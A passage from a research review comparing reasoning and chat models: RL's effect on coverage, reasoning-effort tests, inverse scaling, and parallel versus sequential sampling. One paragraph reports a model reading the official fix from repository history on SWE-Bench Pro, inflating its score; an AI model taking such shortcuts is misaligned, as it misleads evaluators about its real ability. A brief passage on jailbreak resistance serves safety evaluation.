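| GPT-4o, a chat model | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

A model small enough for a laptop could thus solve three times as many competition problems as GPT-4o. But it was considerably worse at science questions and coding, so it had not acquired all of R1's abilities.

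This makes it hard to keep the ability within the organisation that first develops it. The search for good reasoning takes a lot of computing power but has to happen only once, and a group that can't generate millions of trial answers can still train on the results. A developer that publishes reasoning text, or releases a model that produces it, passes on much of the benefit immediately. Hiding the reasoning, as the American companies do, should slow this down, although final answers also carry some information, as the OpenAI text in DeepSeek's training data suggests. DeepSeek also notes that copying has a limit, because developers may still need stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs to go beyond the best existing model.

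### Does the training add ability?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether trained models solve new problems or only solve the same ones more reliably. It compares coverage before and after training, counting a problem as within the base model's reach if the model solves it even once in a few hundred attempts.

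The experiments used publicly available pairs of models, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and one Llama model, on six mathematics benchmarks. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Further tests covered coding and questions about images.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models beat the base models in every comparison. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

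Two invented problems show how this can happen. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, so average accuracy on one attempt rises from 16% to 40%. But the trained model's coverage can never exceed 50%. The base model overtakes the trained model at seven attempts and reaches 93% coverage at a hundred.

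Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The base models were evidently not just guessing, although these samples are small.

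The researchers also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, though on only two AIME problems. The solutions resembled those the base model was most likely to write, which suggests that training had made solutions it already favored more frequent. By contrast, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, which Yue and colleagues take as evidence that it had learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

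If their interpretation is right, anyone who can sample an older open model and check its answers can get much of a reasoning model's ability.

### Longer training, stricter scoring and better sampling

Nvidia's ProRL researchers argued that most training runs had stopped too early. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems its base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had seen coverage shrink as training continued. The two groups therefore disagree about the effect of longer training, though they also used different data and training settings.

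Wen and colleagues question the scoring in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They conclude that training promotes correct reasoning, and that counting answers alone hides this. Their objection is strongest for benchmarks with short numerical answers. It is weakest for code, where a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess, and Yue and colleagues found the crossing there as well. CoT-Pass@K also depends on judging long chains of reasoning correctly.

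Aayush Karan and Yilun Du supported the opposite view in 2025 by changing how they sampled from a base model, without training it further. Their procedure repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and favours versions whose full text has a high probability under the base model. They reported single-answer accuracy close to that of reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. The procedure takes more computation per answer but needs no reward or checker. For the problems it solves, the necessary knowledge was already in the base model.

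### Results from 2026

Many of the published crossings are statistically weak. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that coverage at 100 and at 101 attempts comes from nearly the same answers, so separate error bars at each point can't establish that two curves cross. Yang counted a crossing only if the trained model clearly led at some number of attempts and the base model clearly led at a larger number. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, one narrowly passed, and none passed after a correction for the number of comparisons. Yue and colleagues had relied on four of the nine.

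The limit on response length also affects the result. At 8,000 tokens, one base model did not finish 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and each unfinished answer counted as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. Cutting both models off at the same length can therefore exaggerate the benefit of training.

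Yang still found that some trained models fell behind their base when given more attempts. On 1,060 competition problems that he had checked for overlap with one model's training set, two 1.5-billion-parameter models, including the ProRL model, fell behind between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models did not fall behind within 128 attempts. The "base" models in these comparisons had already learned long reasoning by distillation, so the tests concern what reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model. Yang also trained models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is closer to an ordinary base model. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind it at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout, in line with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

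Yang found that the shared base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On average, training improved performance on hard problems. The trained model did worse at large numbers of attempts because it kept arriving at the same wrong answer on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve. Giving it up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from usually didn't help. The study is a single-author preprint that tests small models, but it explains how ProRL and Yue and colleagues could each have been partly right, since the same training can make a model solve one hard problem reliably and stop solving another.

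*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such losses. It treats training as changing how often a model uses each strategy in a set shared across problems. Once the strategies are specialised, any update that raises average single-attempt accuracy must lower the success rate on some problem. The proof assumes that the strategies already exist, so it doesn't show whether training creates new ones.

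*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. It proposes that training improves the small steps a model can already perform, until the model can combine them into solutions the base model never produced. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 20% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 10 million attempts, and would need over 22 million attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. No single step is new, but solving the whole problem is in practice a new ability, because sampling the base model millions of times is impractical.

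A model receives no reward from problems it never solves. To address this, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum that controls the order and difficulty of the training problems, so that success on easier ones prepares the model for harder ones.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests several explanations of one trained model's gain on hard competition problems by intervening on its base model. Its subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make". On this account, either model could have written most of the reasoning text, and they differ at a few turning points. This would explain why the two models' solutions resemble each other even though the models differ in what they can solve at a normal budget, but evidence from one pair of models can't show how general the explanation is.

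### From open models to frontier systems

Experiments on open models can establish what training causes. R1-Zero started from its base model's weights, so reinforcement learning accounts for its gain over the base model and for its longer responses. Reinforcement learning mostly makes solutions more reliable, sometimes enough for the model to solve problems that were practically out of reach, though the model also loses the ability to solve a few others. The experiments make it unlikely that reinforcement learning only rearranges old abilities or only adds new ones.

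The balance in the largest current models is much less certain, because most of the work on this dispute used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and short, self-contained problems. Size appears to matter. Reinforcement learning alone took DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model to 47.0% on AIME and its 671-billion-parameter model to at least 71%, which agrees with the theoretical result that a stronger starting model produces more successes for training to reinforce. Yang's 7-billion-parameter models also kept their coverage where the smaller ones lost some, although two pairs of each size are too few to establish a trend. Yue and colleagues suggest that the new reasoning they didn't find might come from continued scaling and from training in which a model acts over many turns and receives the results of its actions.

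Outsiders can't run the same comparison on the leading closed models, because it requires access to the base model as well as the trained one. They can vary a finished model's reasoning effort, which measures the effect of longer reasoning but not the effect of training, because the training is the same at every setting.

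## Controlled tests of long reasoning against direct answers

Researchers test the effect of reasoning effort by giving one model the same questions at several effort settings, keeping the prompt and tools fixed, and comparing the scores. Any difference then comes from the setting or from chance.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort levels in eight models from 2026. At each level, every model attempted competition mathematics problems (AIME 2026) ten times, graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) four times, and two sets of agent tasks once. The agent tasks were command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) and changes to real software (SWE-Bench Pro).

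Turning reasoning off doesn't quite produce a chat model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest setting. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted 113 tokens typical of reflection in the answers Qwen3-8B gave to the MATH-500 problems with thinking switched off, and none in those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B's answers with thinking off were almost three times as long as the chat model's. Qwen3-8B had moved some of its working into the visible answer, so comparing its two modes probably understates what reasoning adds.

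### What more effort buys

The largest gains come on problems with several dependent steps that the model solves only some of the time. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), a paper on chip design, collects developers' published figures for their own models, in which Qwen3-4B scored 55.9% on graduate-level science with thinking on and 41.7% with it off. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data work at the scale of a large company, GPT-6 Sol's mean score rose with each increase in effort, from 19.5 at low to 36.8 at extra-high. *CaveBench* (2026) uses six-step questions, with linked steps, about physical apparatus shown in images. OpenAI's Sol scored 59.5% at low effort and 74.0% at high. Its score on driven pendulums rose from 40% to 100%, but there were only ten of those questions.

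Three other studies recorded the price. *cua-speedrun* (2026) times models that operate a computer, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests work in a shared team workspace, and *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) compares models' analyses of particle-physics data with an expert's.

| Task | Model and change in effort | Score | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Eight reasoning benchmarks | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 25 to 100 | 67.1 → 76.3 | 2.5× output tokens | Wei et al. |
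| Operating a computer | GPT-5.6 Luna, medium to high | 75.6 → 81.6 | 1.4× time | *cua-speedrun* |
| Teamwork | Claude Opus 5.5, default to high | 71.0 → 76.8 | 4.8× dollars | *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates* |
| Teamwork | Kimi K3.1 Pro, default to high | 59.9 → 56.1 | 1.0× dollars | *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates* |
| Particle physics | Claude Opus 5.5, default to max | 36 → 38 | 2.0× dollars | *HEP-Ex-Bench* |

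The particle-physics result suggests a threshold in effort. At low effort, all three of Claude Opus 5.5's sessions scored 11% or less of the expert's result. At higher effort, scores varied more between sessions at the same setting than between settings. The three sessions at the default effort ranged from 8% to 89%, so three sessions per level are too few to tell whether raising effort above the default helps.

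In coding, part of the apparent gain from longer reasoning can come from finding the answer instead of working it out. SWE-Bench Pro's original environment can expose the official fix in the software's history. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When they removed the history and restricted network access, its extra-high score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models scored lower in the corrected environment at their highest effort. A model's tendency to search harder for a way around the task is relevant to a security evaluator, but the benchmark score doesn't measure it.

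Extra reasoning effort also costs money on tasks that don't need it. On tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on such software tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it made 28.4 model calls instead of 14.7 and reread a growing history at each one. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

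Sun and colleagues also emphasise tasks that a model solved at one level and failed at a higher one. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high on Terminal-Bench, it gained five tasks and lost eight, finishing with 73 of 89. Most such losses may be due to chance. If a model solves a task 80% of the time at both levels, it will solve it at the lower level and fail at the higher one in 16% of paired runs. Sun and colleagues ran another benchmark four times and found such losses at about the rate expected from chance.

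One proposed policy starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an outside check fails. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%, compared with always using the highest effort. But the policy allows two attempts and the fixed setting only one, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone. The policy also needs a reliable check, which a planner or forecaster usually lacks.

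### When the training differs too

Many published studies compare a reasoning model with a separately trained chat model. *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) found that "Think" versions of open models consistently beat "Instruct" versions at recall and state tracking, often by a wide margin. That fits the theory that writing out a chain of reasoning helps with state tracking. But the two versions differ in training as well as in how much they write, so the margin combines both effects.

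On more ordinary tasks, the training can hurt performance. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) compared several distilled reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. The worst case was s1.1-32B, built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 77.26 to 37.34, while inference costs rose by 250%. The paper's introduction gives the drop in score as 47%, but the scores work out to a 52% drop.

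Zhao and colleagues then reran s1.1-32B with the reasoning section closed before the model could write anything in it, and separately with its reasoning replaced by a summary GPT-4o wrote. The table shows percentages; for StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, it gives the share refused.

| Test | Chat base | s1.1-32B | Reasoning skipped | Reasoning summarised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.26 | 37.34 | 42.33 | 54.16 |
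| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 67.07 | 43.77 | 48.38 | 69.61 |
| StrongReject (refusals) | 95.00 | 49.38 | 64.79 | 53.96 |

Skipping the reasoning recovered only 5 of the 40 points lost on IFEval, so most of that loss came from the training, and a user can't undo it by asking for a quick answer. On general knowledge, however, GPT-4o's summary brought the score back above the chat base's, so the model still had most of the knowledge and its long reasoning had lowered the score. GPT-4o may have contributed to this recovery by correcting mistakes while summarising.

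Reasoning doesn't always make a model worse at following instructions. QwQ-32B, which its developers trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, followed instructions better with its reasoning (75.60) than without it (64.51). DeepSeek's later training stages for R1 likewise improved its answers to general requests. R1-Distill-Llama-70B did get worse, but it scored only 13 points lower on IFEval than the chat model it was built from. The loss seems to depend on what else the training includes.

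When Zhao and colleagues skipped the reasoning of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, it resisted 89% of the jailbreak prompts in one test, compared with 28% when it reasoned. The chat model it was built from resisted 19.5%. Anyone assessing misuse risk who tests safeguards only with reasoning off could badly overestimate how well they work.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where a model does worse the longer it reasons. The simplest task describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant material, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. In one version, the distraction is a riddle that gives a 61% probability that the fruits are of certain varieties, and in another it is Python code. Each version had 2,500 questions, with one to five distractors.

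The researchers varied length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for a particular reasoning budget, such as 0, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. In the natural setup, they left the length to the model, collected five answers per question and sorted them from shortest to longest.

Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect on the riddles with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer in either setup. With the Python distractors, its accuracy fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. OpenAI's o3 improved with longer reasoning on the same Python questions. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five riddles dropped from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but only in the natural setup. The controlled results are better evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy, since in the natural setup a model may write more on questions it was already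 likely to get wrong.

In a second task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When they reasoned longer, they shifted from sensible assumptions to plausible but irrelevant features. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this. The third task was to solve logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, for example to work out where the person who likes salmon stands. All the models did worse on these puzzles when they reasoned longer. Of these tasks, the puzzles are the most like planning under many constraints, where longer reasoning might seem most useful.

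These tasks are designed to mislead models. The same researchers found that accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as reasoning got longer. But irrelevant material is common in real work, and an intelligence file or a captured hard disk contains far more of it than a riddle about fruit. Gema and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to test models on cluttered inputs as well as clean ones.

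Models also differ in how much they benefit from longer reasoning. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models on AIME and GPQA problems. Because models write more on harder problems, a plain comparison would make long reasoning look worse than it is. The researchers therefore compared short and long attempts only on problems where a model had produced both.

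On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of its short attempts and 48% of its long ones, while Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of its short attempts and 45% of its long ones. On easy problems, every model was right more often in short attempts. Agarwal and colleagues call models like R1 "short-horizon" and models like Qwen3-32B "long-horizon", and suspect that the reinforcement learning algorithm causes the difference.

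The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest. On hard problems, two of the three short-horizon models did equally well with short and long attempts, and one of the three long-horizon models gained only one percentage point from longer attempts. The explanation is also untested, because the researchers compared finished models and did not train one base model with both algorithms. The results do show that the same token budget can suit one model and handicap another, so a fair test needs to find each model's best length.

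### *The Illusion of Thinking* and the reply

The best-known study of model failures is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles its length. The models had to list every move and could not run programs.

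The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its chat counterpart, V3. On easy puzzles, direct answers did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, reasoning gave a clear advantage, which is direct evidence of a gain in multi-step planning. On hard puzzles, accuracy fell to zero with or without reasoning. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

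Alex Lawsen responded within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. He argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and that some models wrote this in their output when they stopped. He also wrote that the study counted models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, namely those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. When he asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they wrote it correctly. Lawsen later said that he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

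The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable is correct, and it invalidates the results for those puzzles. Output limits can explain failures on the Tower of Hanoi only from 13 disks up. At about ten tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens fits the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks but not the 8,191 needed for 13. The models were already failing at around ten disks, which takes 1,023 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and neither objection accounts for that result.

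Accumulated errors may explain much of the rest. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and 12 disks less than 2% of the time. A constant error rate thus produces what looks like a collapse, without any change in how the model reasons. Accumulated errors don't explain why the models wrote less near the limit.

The remaining disagreement is about what the test should measure. Apple's researchers tested whether models can carry out a long procedure in their own text, and the models they tested mostly could not. Lawsen's program shows that the models knew the procedure. In cyber operations or military planning, a reasoning system would normally have tools and could write and run the program. Apple's result is most relevant to work that a program cannot do, such as following a long chain of moves and countermoves in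 a negotiation.

### Agents in 21 of 36 combinations

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. It compared higher with lower reasoning effort in four 2025 models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. More effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, another figure often cited as evidence that reasoning backfires.

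The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Sun and colleagues repeat the claim. But the 21 combinations include ties. If effort had no consistent effect, about half of the 36 combinations would have lower accuracy by chance and some others would tie, so 21 is close to the expected number. "High" effort was also modest, since for the Claude models it meant a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens.

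Liu (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard's published records in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* and also found errors in the scoring. On TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark, the general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader. The grader ran on only 51% of the agent's episodes, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them, the agent's accuracy on 41 of the 50 tasks rose from 30% to 43%. Some of the 36 comparisons may depend on these scores. Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted costs twice in 70 of 134 runs. The maintainers confirmed both errors.

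An unchanged score can also mean that a test is too easy. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two programming tasks and got the same score every time, because the model already had full marks at the default setting. On one task, the highest level still cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The 21 of 36 therefore support only the narrow conclusion that a small increase in reasoning did not reliably help the agents of 2025.

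### Failures that persist in 2026

Newer models still sometimes do worse with more reasoning, though less uniformly. On the *CaveBench* questions where Sol gained 14.5 points, Gemini's score fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. *Argo-Bench* found several small drops above medium effort, all under two points and within the margin of error. Qwen 3.8 Max, one of the models whose scores dropped, accounted for all 65 runs that exhausted the context window. Its window is shorter than the others', and longer reasoning fills it sooner.

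Kimi K3.1 Pro's drop in the teamwork test has a clearer explanation. The study included 28 tasks that the model could solve alone. In the team setting, solving them required noticing a problem that no one had been assigned. The model passed 52% of these runs at the default effort and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more tokens but made only 54 tool calls per run, down from 89. It concentrated on its assigned task and read less of the shared workspace, where it would have found the problem. The other five models improved overall at high effort, by 2.7 to 5.7 points.

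Reasoning also adds little when a task has few steps or when the model misjudges the evidence from the start. On *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt included one example, and Gemma4-31B did about equally well with or without thinking on the four easiest tasks. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judge sources. The models responded to how methodical a source sounded but ignored whether its statistics were possible. Thinking changed how strongly some models responded to a methodical tone, but it didn't help any of them tell valid statistics from impossible ones. This weakness matters for forecasting and intelligence work, where a longer analysis may build on a bad source.

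More reasoning can't replace an observation the model never made. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), agents explored mazes in which they had to work out what a switch did. Extended thinking raised the number of mazes solved only from 27 to 30 of 45. Kimi and Qwen explored more of the maze than Claude and used more than 20 times as many tokens for each new tile they discovered, yet each solved one episode, while Claude solved four. But Claude wrote less reasoning when it most needed to reconsider, with a median of 234 tokens after a move that changed nothing and 579 after a move that made progress.

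## Controlled tests of parallel sampling and answer selection

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) divides parallel sampling into generation, which produces the candidate solutions, and verification, which selects the one the user gets. A test that reports only the final score can't show which step went wrong.

Self-consistency, introduced in 2022, is a method of voting over many chains of thought. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the work that followed. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that coverage kept rising with more samples, while voting and learned scoring levelled off. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that a small model with enough test-time compute could match a much larger one on problems the small model already solved some of the time. Of seven earlier comparisons that used a model to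 select answers, five did not count that model's computation against the budget.

### Selection rules

Four rules cover most of the experiments.

| Rule | How it chooses | What it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Takes the most common final answer | Short answers that match exactly when they agree | None |
| Best-of-N with a scorer | Takes the answer with the highest score from a trained model | Training data with known answers | One scoring run per attempt |
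| Testing | Takes the program that passes the most tests | Answers that a computer can run, and example tests | Running the programs |
| Judging model | Has a model read or rate the attempts and pick one | A model that can recognise a right answer | Sometimes as much as another attempt |

Voting adds almost no computation, but it only works when separate attempts can produce matching answers. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, point out that this rules out voting for competitive programming, since two correct programs can look quite different. Voting also needs at least three attempts, because two different answers would tie.

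A good scorer can select answers much more accurately than a vote. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares the two on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 32 attempts per problem, the vote selected a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and the scorer 3.1%. These figures cover only problems with at least one right and one wrong attempt, so they don't show how many problems the system solves overall.

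Models used as judges have a weaker record. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a single model rated each candidate answer from 0 to 10. On every benchmark, choosing by these ratings achieved almost none of the improvement possible from better selection, and it sometimes made results worse. Choosing by agreement among different models achieved all of the possible improvement on AIME 2024, but that exam has only 30 problems, and selection matters on only a few of them. According to the paper, more elaborate prompts could improve a single judge.

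Judging also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents. The judges were less accurate when they picked the sound piece of work from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with only one. Some of this drop is expected from arithmetic alone, since a judge that prefers the right answer to any single rival 90% of the time will prefer it to all five rivals only 59% of the time if its errors are independent. The drop was largest when judges compared long records of how each agent had worked, as they would need to for a long cyber operation or planning task.

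A judge that beats the vote may be solving the question itself instead of selecting among the attempts. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, notes that a strong verifier can do this and then pick the candidate that matches its answer. Weak verifiers relied on an answer's position in the list instead of the video. The study also found real gains from selection, including one of 7.94 percentage points over a vote. But if a stronger model does the judging, an evaluator can't credit the whole result to the model that wrote the attempts.

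### Independent attempts or repeated revision

A system with tokens left over can generate a new answer from scratch, or show the model its earlier answer and ask for a better one. Revision has the apparent advantage of letting the model build on its earlier work, but two seemingly careful comparisons reached opposite conclusions about which method works better.

Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested parallel sampling against repeated revision on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For mathematics, they compared a vote over independent solutions with a chain of up to eight revisions, in which the model was shown either only its last answer or all its previous answers. With the same number of solutions, parallel sampling did better in both subjects. In mathematics, simply asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and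 fix mistakes.

They then tested three explanations for the gap. The first was that parallel sampling does better because it uses a vote to choose the answer. But the gap remained when they also took a vote among the revisions, and even a perfect verifier didn't close it. Selection did help with programming, partly because it recovered correct programs that later revisions had broken.

The second explanation was that earlier answers make the prompt too long. To test this, they put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems on a single attempt without the extra code and 63.2% with the full 32,000 tokens. Choosing the best of eight attempts gave 77.8% in both cases.

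The remaining explanation, a lack of exploration, had the most support. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was shown its earlier programs, it reasoned much less, in some cases using under 2,000 tokens on average. In one chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program in the fifth, seventh and eighth rounds. Across all the models, revised solutions resembled one another more than independent ones did. Revision caught up on two of three models when the researchers also showed them the errors from the hidden tests, which are unavailable outside an experiment, so that a wrong program always produced new information.

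Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions rather than the number of tokens, which favours parallel sampling because the independent attempts used more reasoning than the revisions. Part of parallel sampling's lead may therefore come from the extra reasoning. The finding is still informative, because nothing prevented the models from thinking longer when they revised.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, compared sequential revision with parallel sampling under equal token limits. Revision did better in 43 of 45 configurations, tied in one and narrowly lost in the other. The largest lead was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six parallel ones.

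| | Gu and colleagues | Sharma and Chopra |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Reasoning models: Qwen3, distilled DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 | Two reasoning models (GPT-OSS) and three chat models (Qwen3 Instruct, Kimi K2) |
| Room for each attempt | Context of 32,000 tokens; no thinking limit for Gemini | 4,096 tokens |
| Matched by | Number of solutions | Maximum tokens |
| Answer after revision | The last one, with votes tested separately | A vote over all rounds, with seven weightings tested |
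| Better method | Parallel | Sequential |

The 4,096-token limit is the most likely reason for the conflict, although neither paper tested this. Competition problems often need far more tokens, and in the 2026 crossover study of small reasoning models, a limit about twice as high still left many answers unfinished. Sharma and Chopra told the model to continue its analysis in each new round, so a single chain of thought could reach 24,576 tokens over six rounds, while each of six parallel attempts had to finish within 4,096. Their experiment mostly compares one long chain of thought with several short ones, whereas Gu and colleagues compared new attempts with revisions of reasoning that the model had already finished.

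The results fit this reading fairly well. The two Qwen3 chat models gained 17 to 47 points from revision on AIME, while the GPT-OSS reasoning models gained at most 17. On multiple-choice science questions, which usually need less working, revision's lead was under 5 points in 11 of 15 configurations. A separate test of Qwen3-30B on the science questions fits less well, because revision stayed 6.6 to 8.9 points ahead as the total budget rose from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. If the token limit explained everything, that lead should have shrunk, though even the largest budget was half the context that Gu and colleagues allowed for one attempt.

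The voting rule explains little of revision's lead over parallel sampling. Sharma and Chopra's preferred rule gives more weight to attempts in which the model assigned high probability to its own words. Compared with a plain majority vote, it added at most 7 points to the accuracy of the revised answers and 3.4 to that of the parallel ones, far less than revision's largest leads. The smaller leads are less certain, because one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points and two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. For GPT-OSS-120B with six revisions on AIME 2024, one table gives 66.7%, while another gives at most 56.7% under any of the seven weightings, which would only tie with parallel sampling.

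### Getting stuck on an answer

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, measured how often systems stop exploring as they revise their answers. They define an attractor as a set of answers that a system is unlikely to leave once it reaches it. They tested every combination of three revision methods, three models and three sets of problems in mathematics and games. The first method passed on a summary of the previous answer, the second wrote a critique and then a revision, and the third repeatedly merged answers from a pool of twelve.

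On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within their first four states. The merging method entered attractors soonest, in 61% to 89% of runs, although it had more answers to draw on from its pool.

Settling on an answer does harm only if the answer is wrong. To find these cases, the researchers compared pairs of runs on the same question that had both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of pairs, one run was stuck among only wrong answers and the other was not. The researchers estimate that escaping such attractors would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points.

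To keep runs from getting stuck, Rance and colleagues switched models at random between calls, on the theory that one model may not repeat another's most common mistake. Mixing GPT-OSS-120B with two much weaker models cut the share of runs that got stuck early from 53% to 32%. Coverage then rose above that of the same number of parallel attempts, which suggests that revision can reach answers that sampling alone would miss. But mixed runs also abandoned right answers more often. A simple mixture ended with lower accuracy than GPT-OSS-120B alone, and only a schedule that balanced mixing with use of the strongest model improved accuracy, by about 2 points. Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models.

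Training a model to check its own work is another way to keep revision useful. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to judge whether programs were correct, using about 160,000 programs already run against tests. The share of programs it accepted that were correct rose from 78% to 89% after training, and the trained model used about 10,000 tokens of reasoning per verdict.

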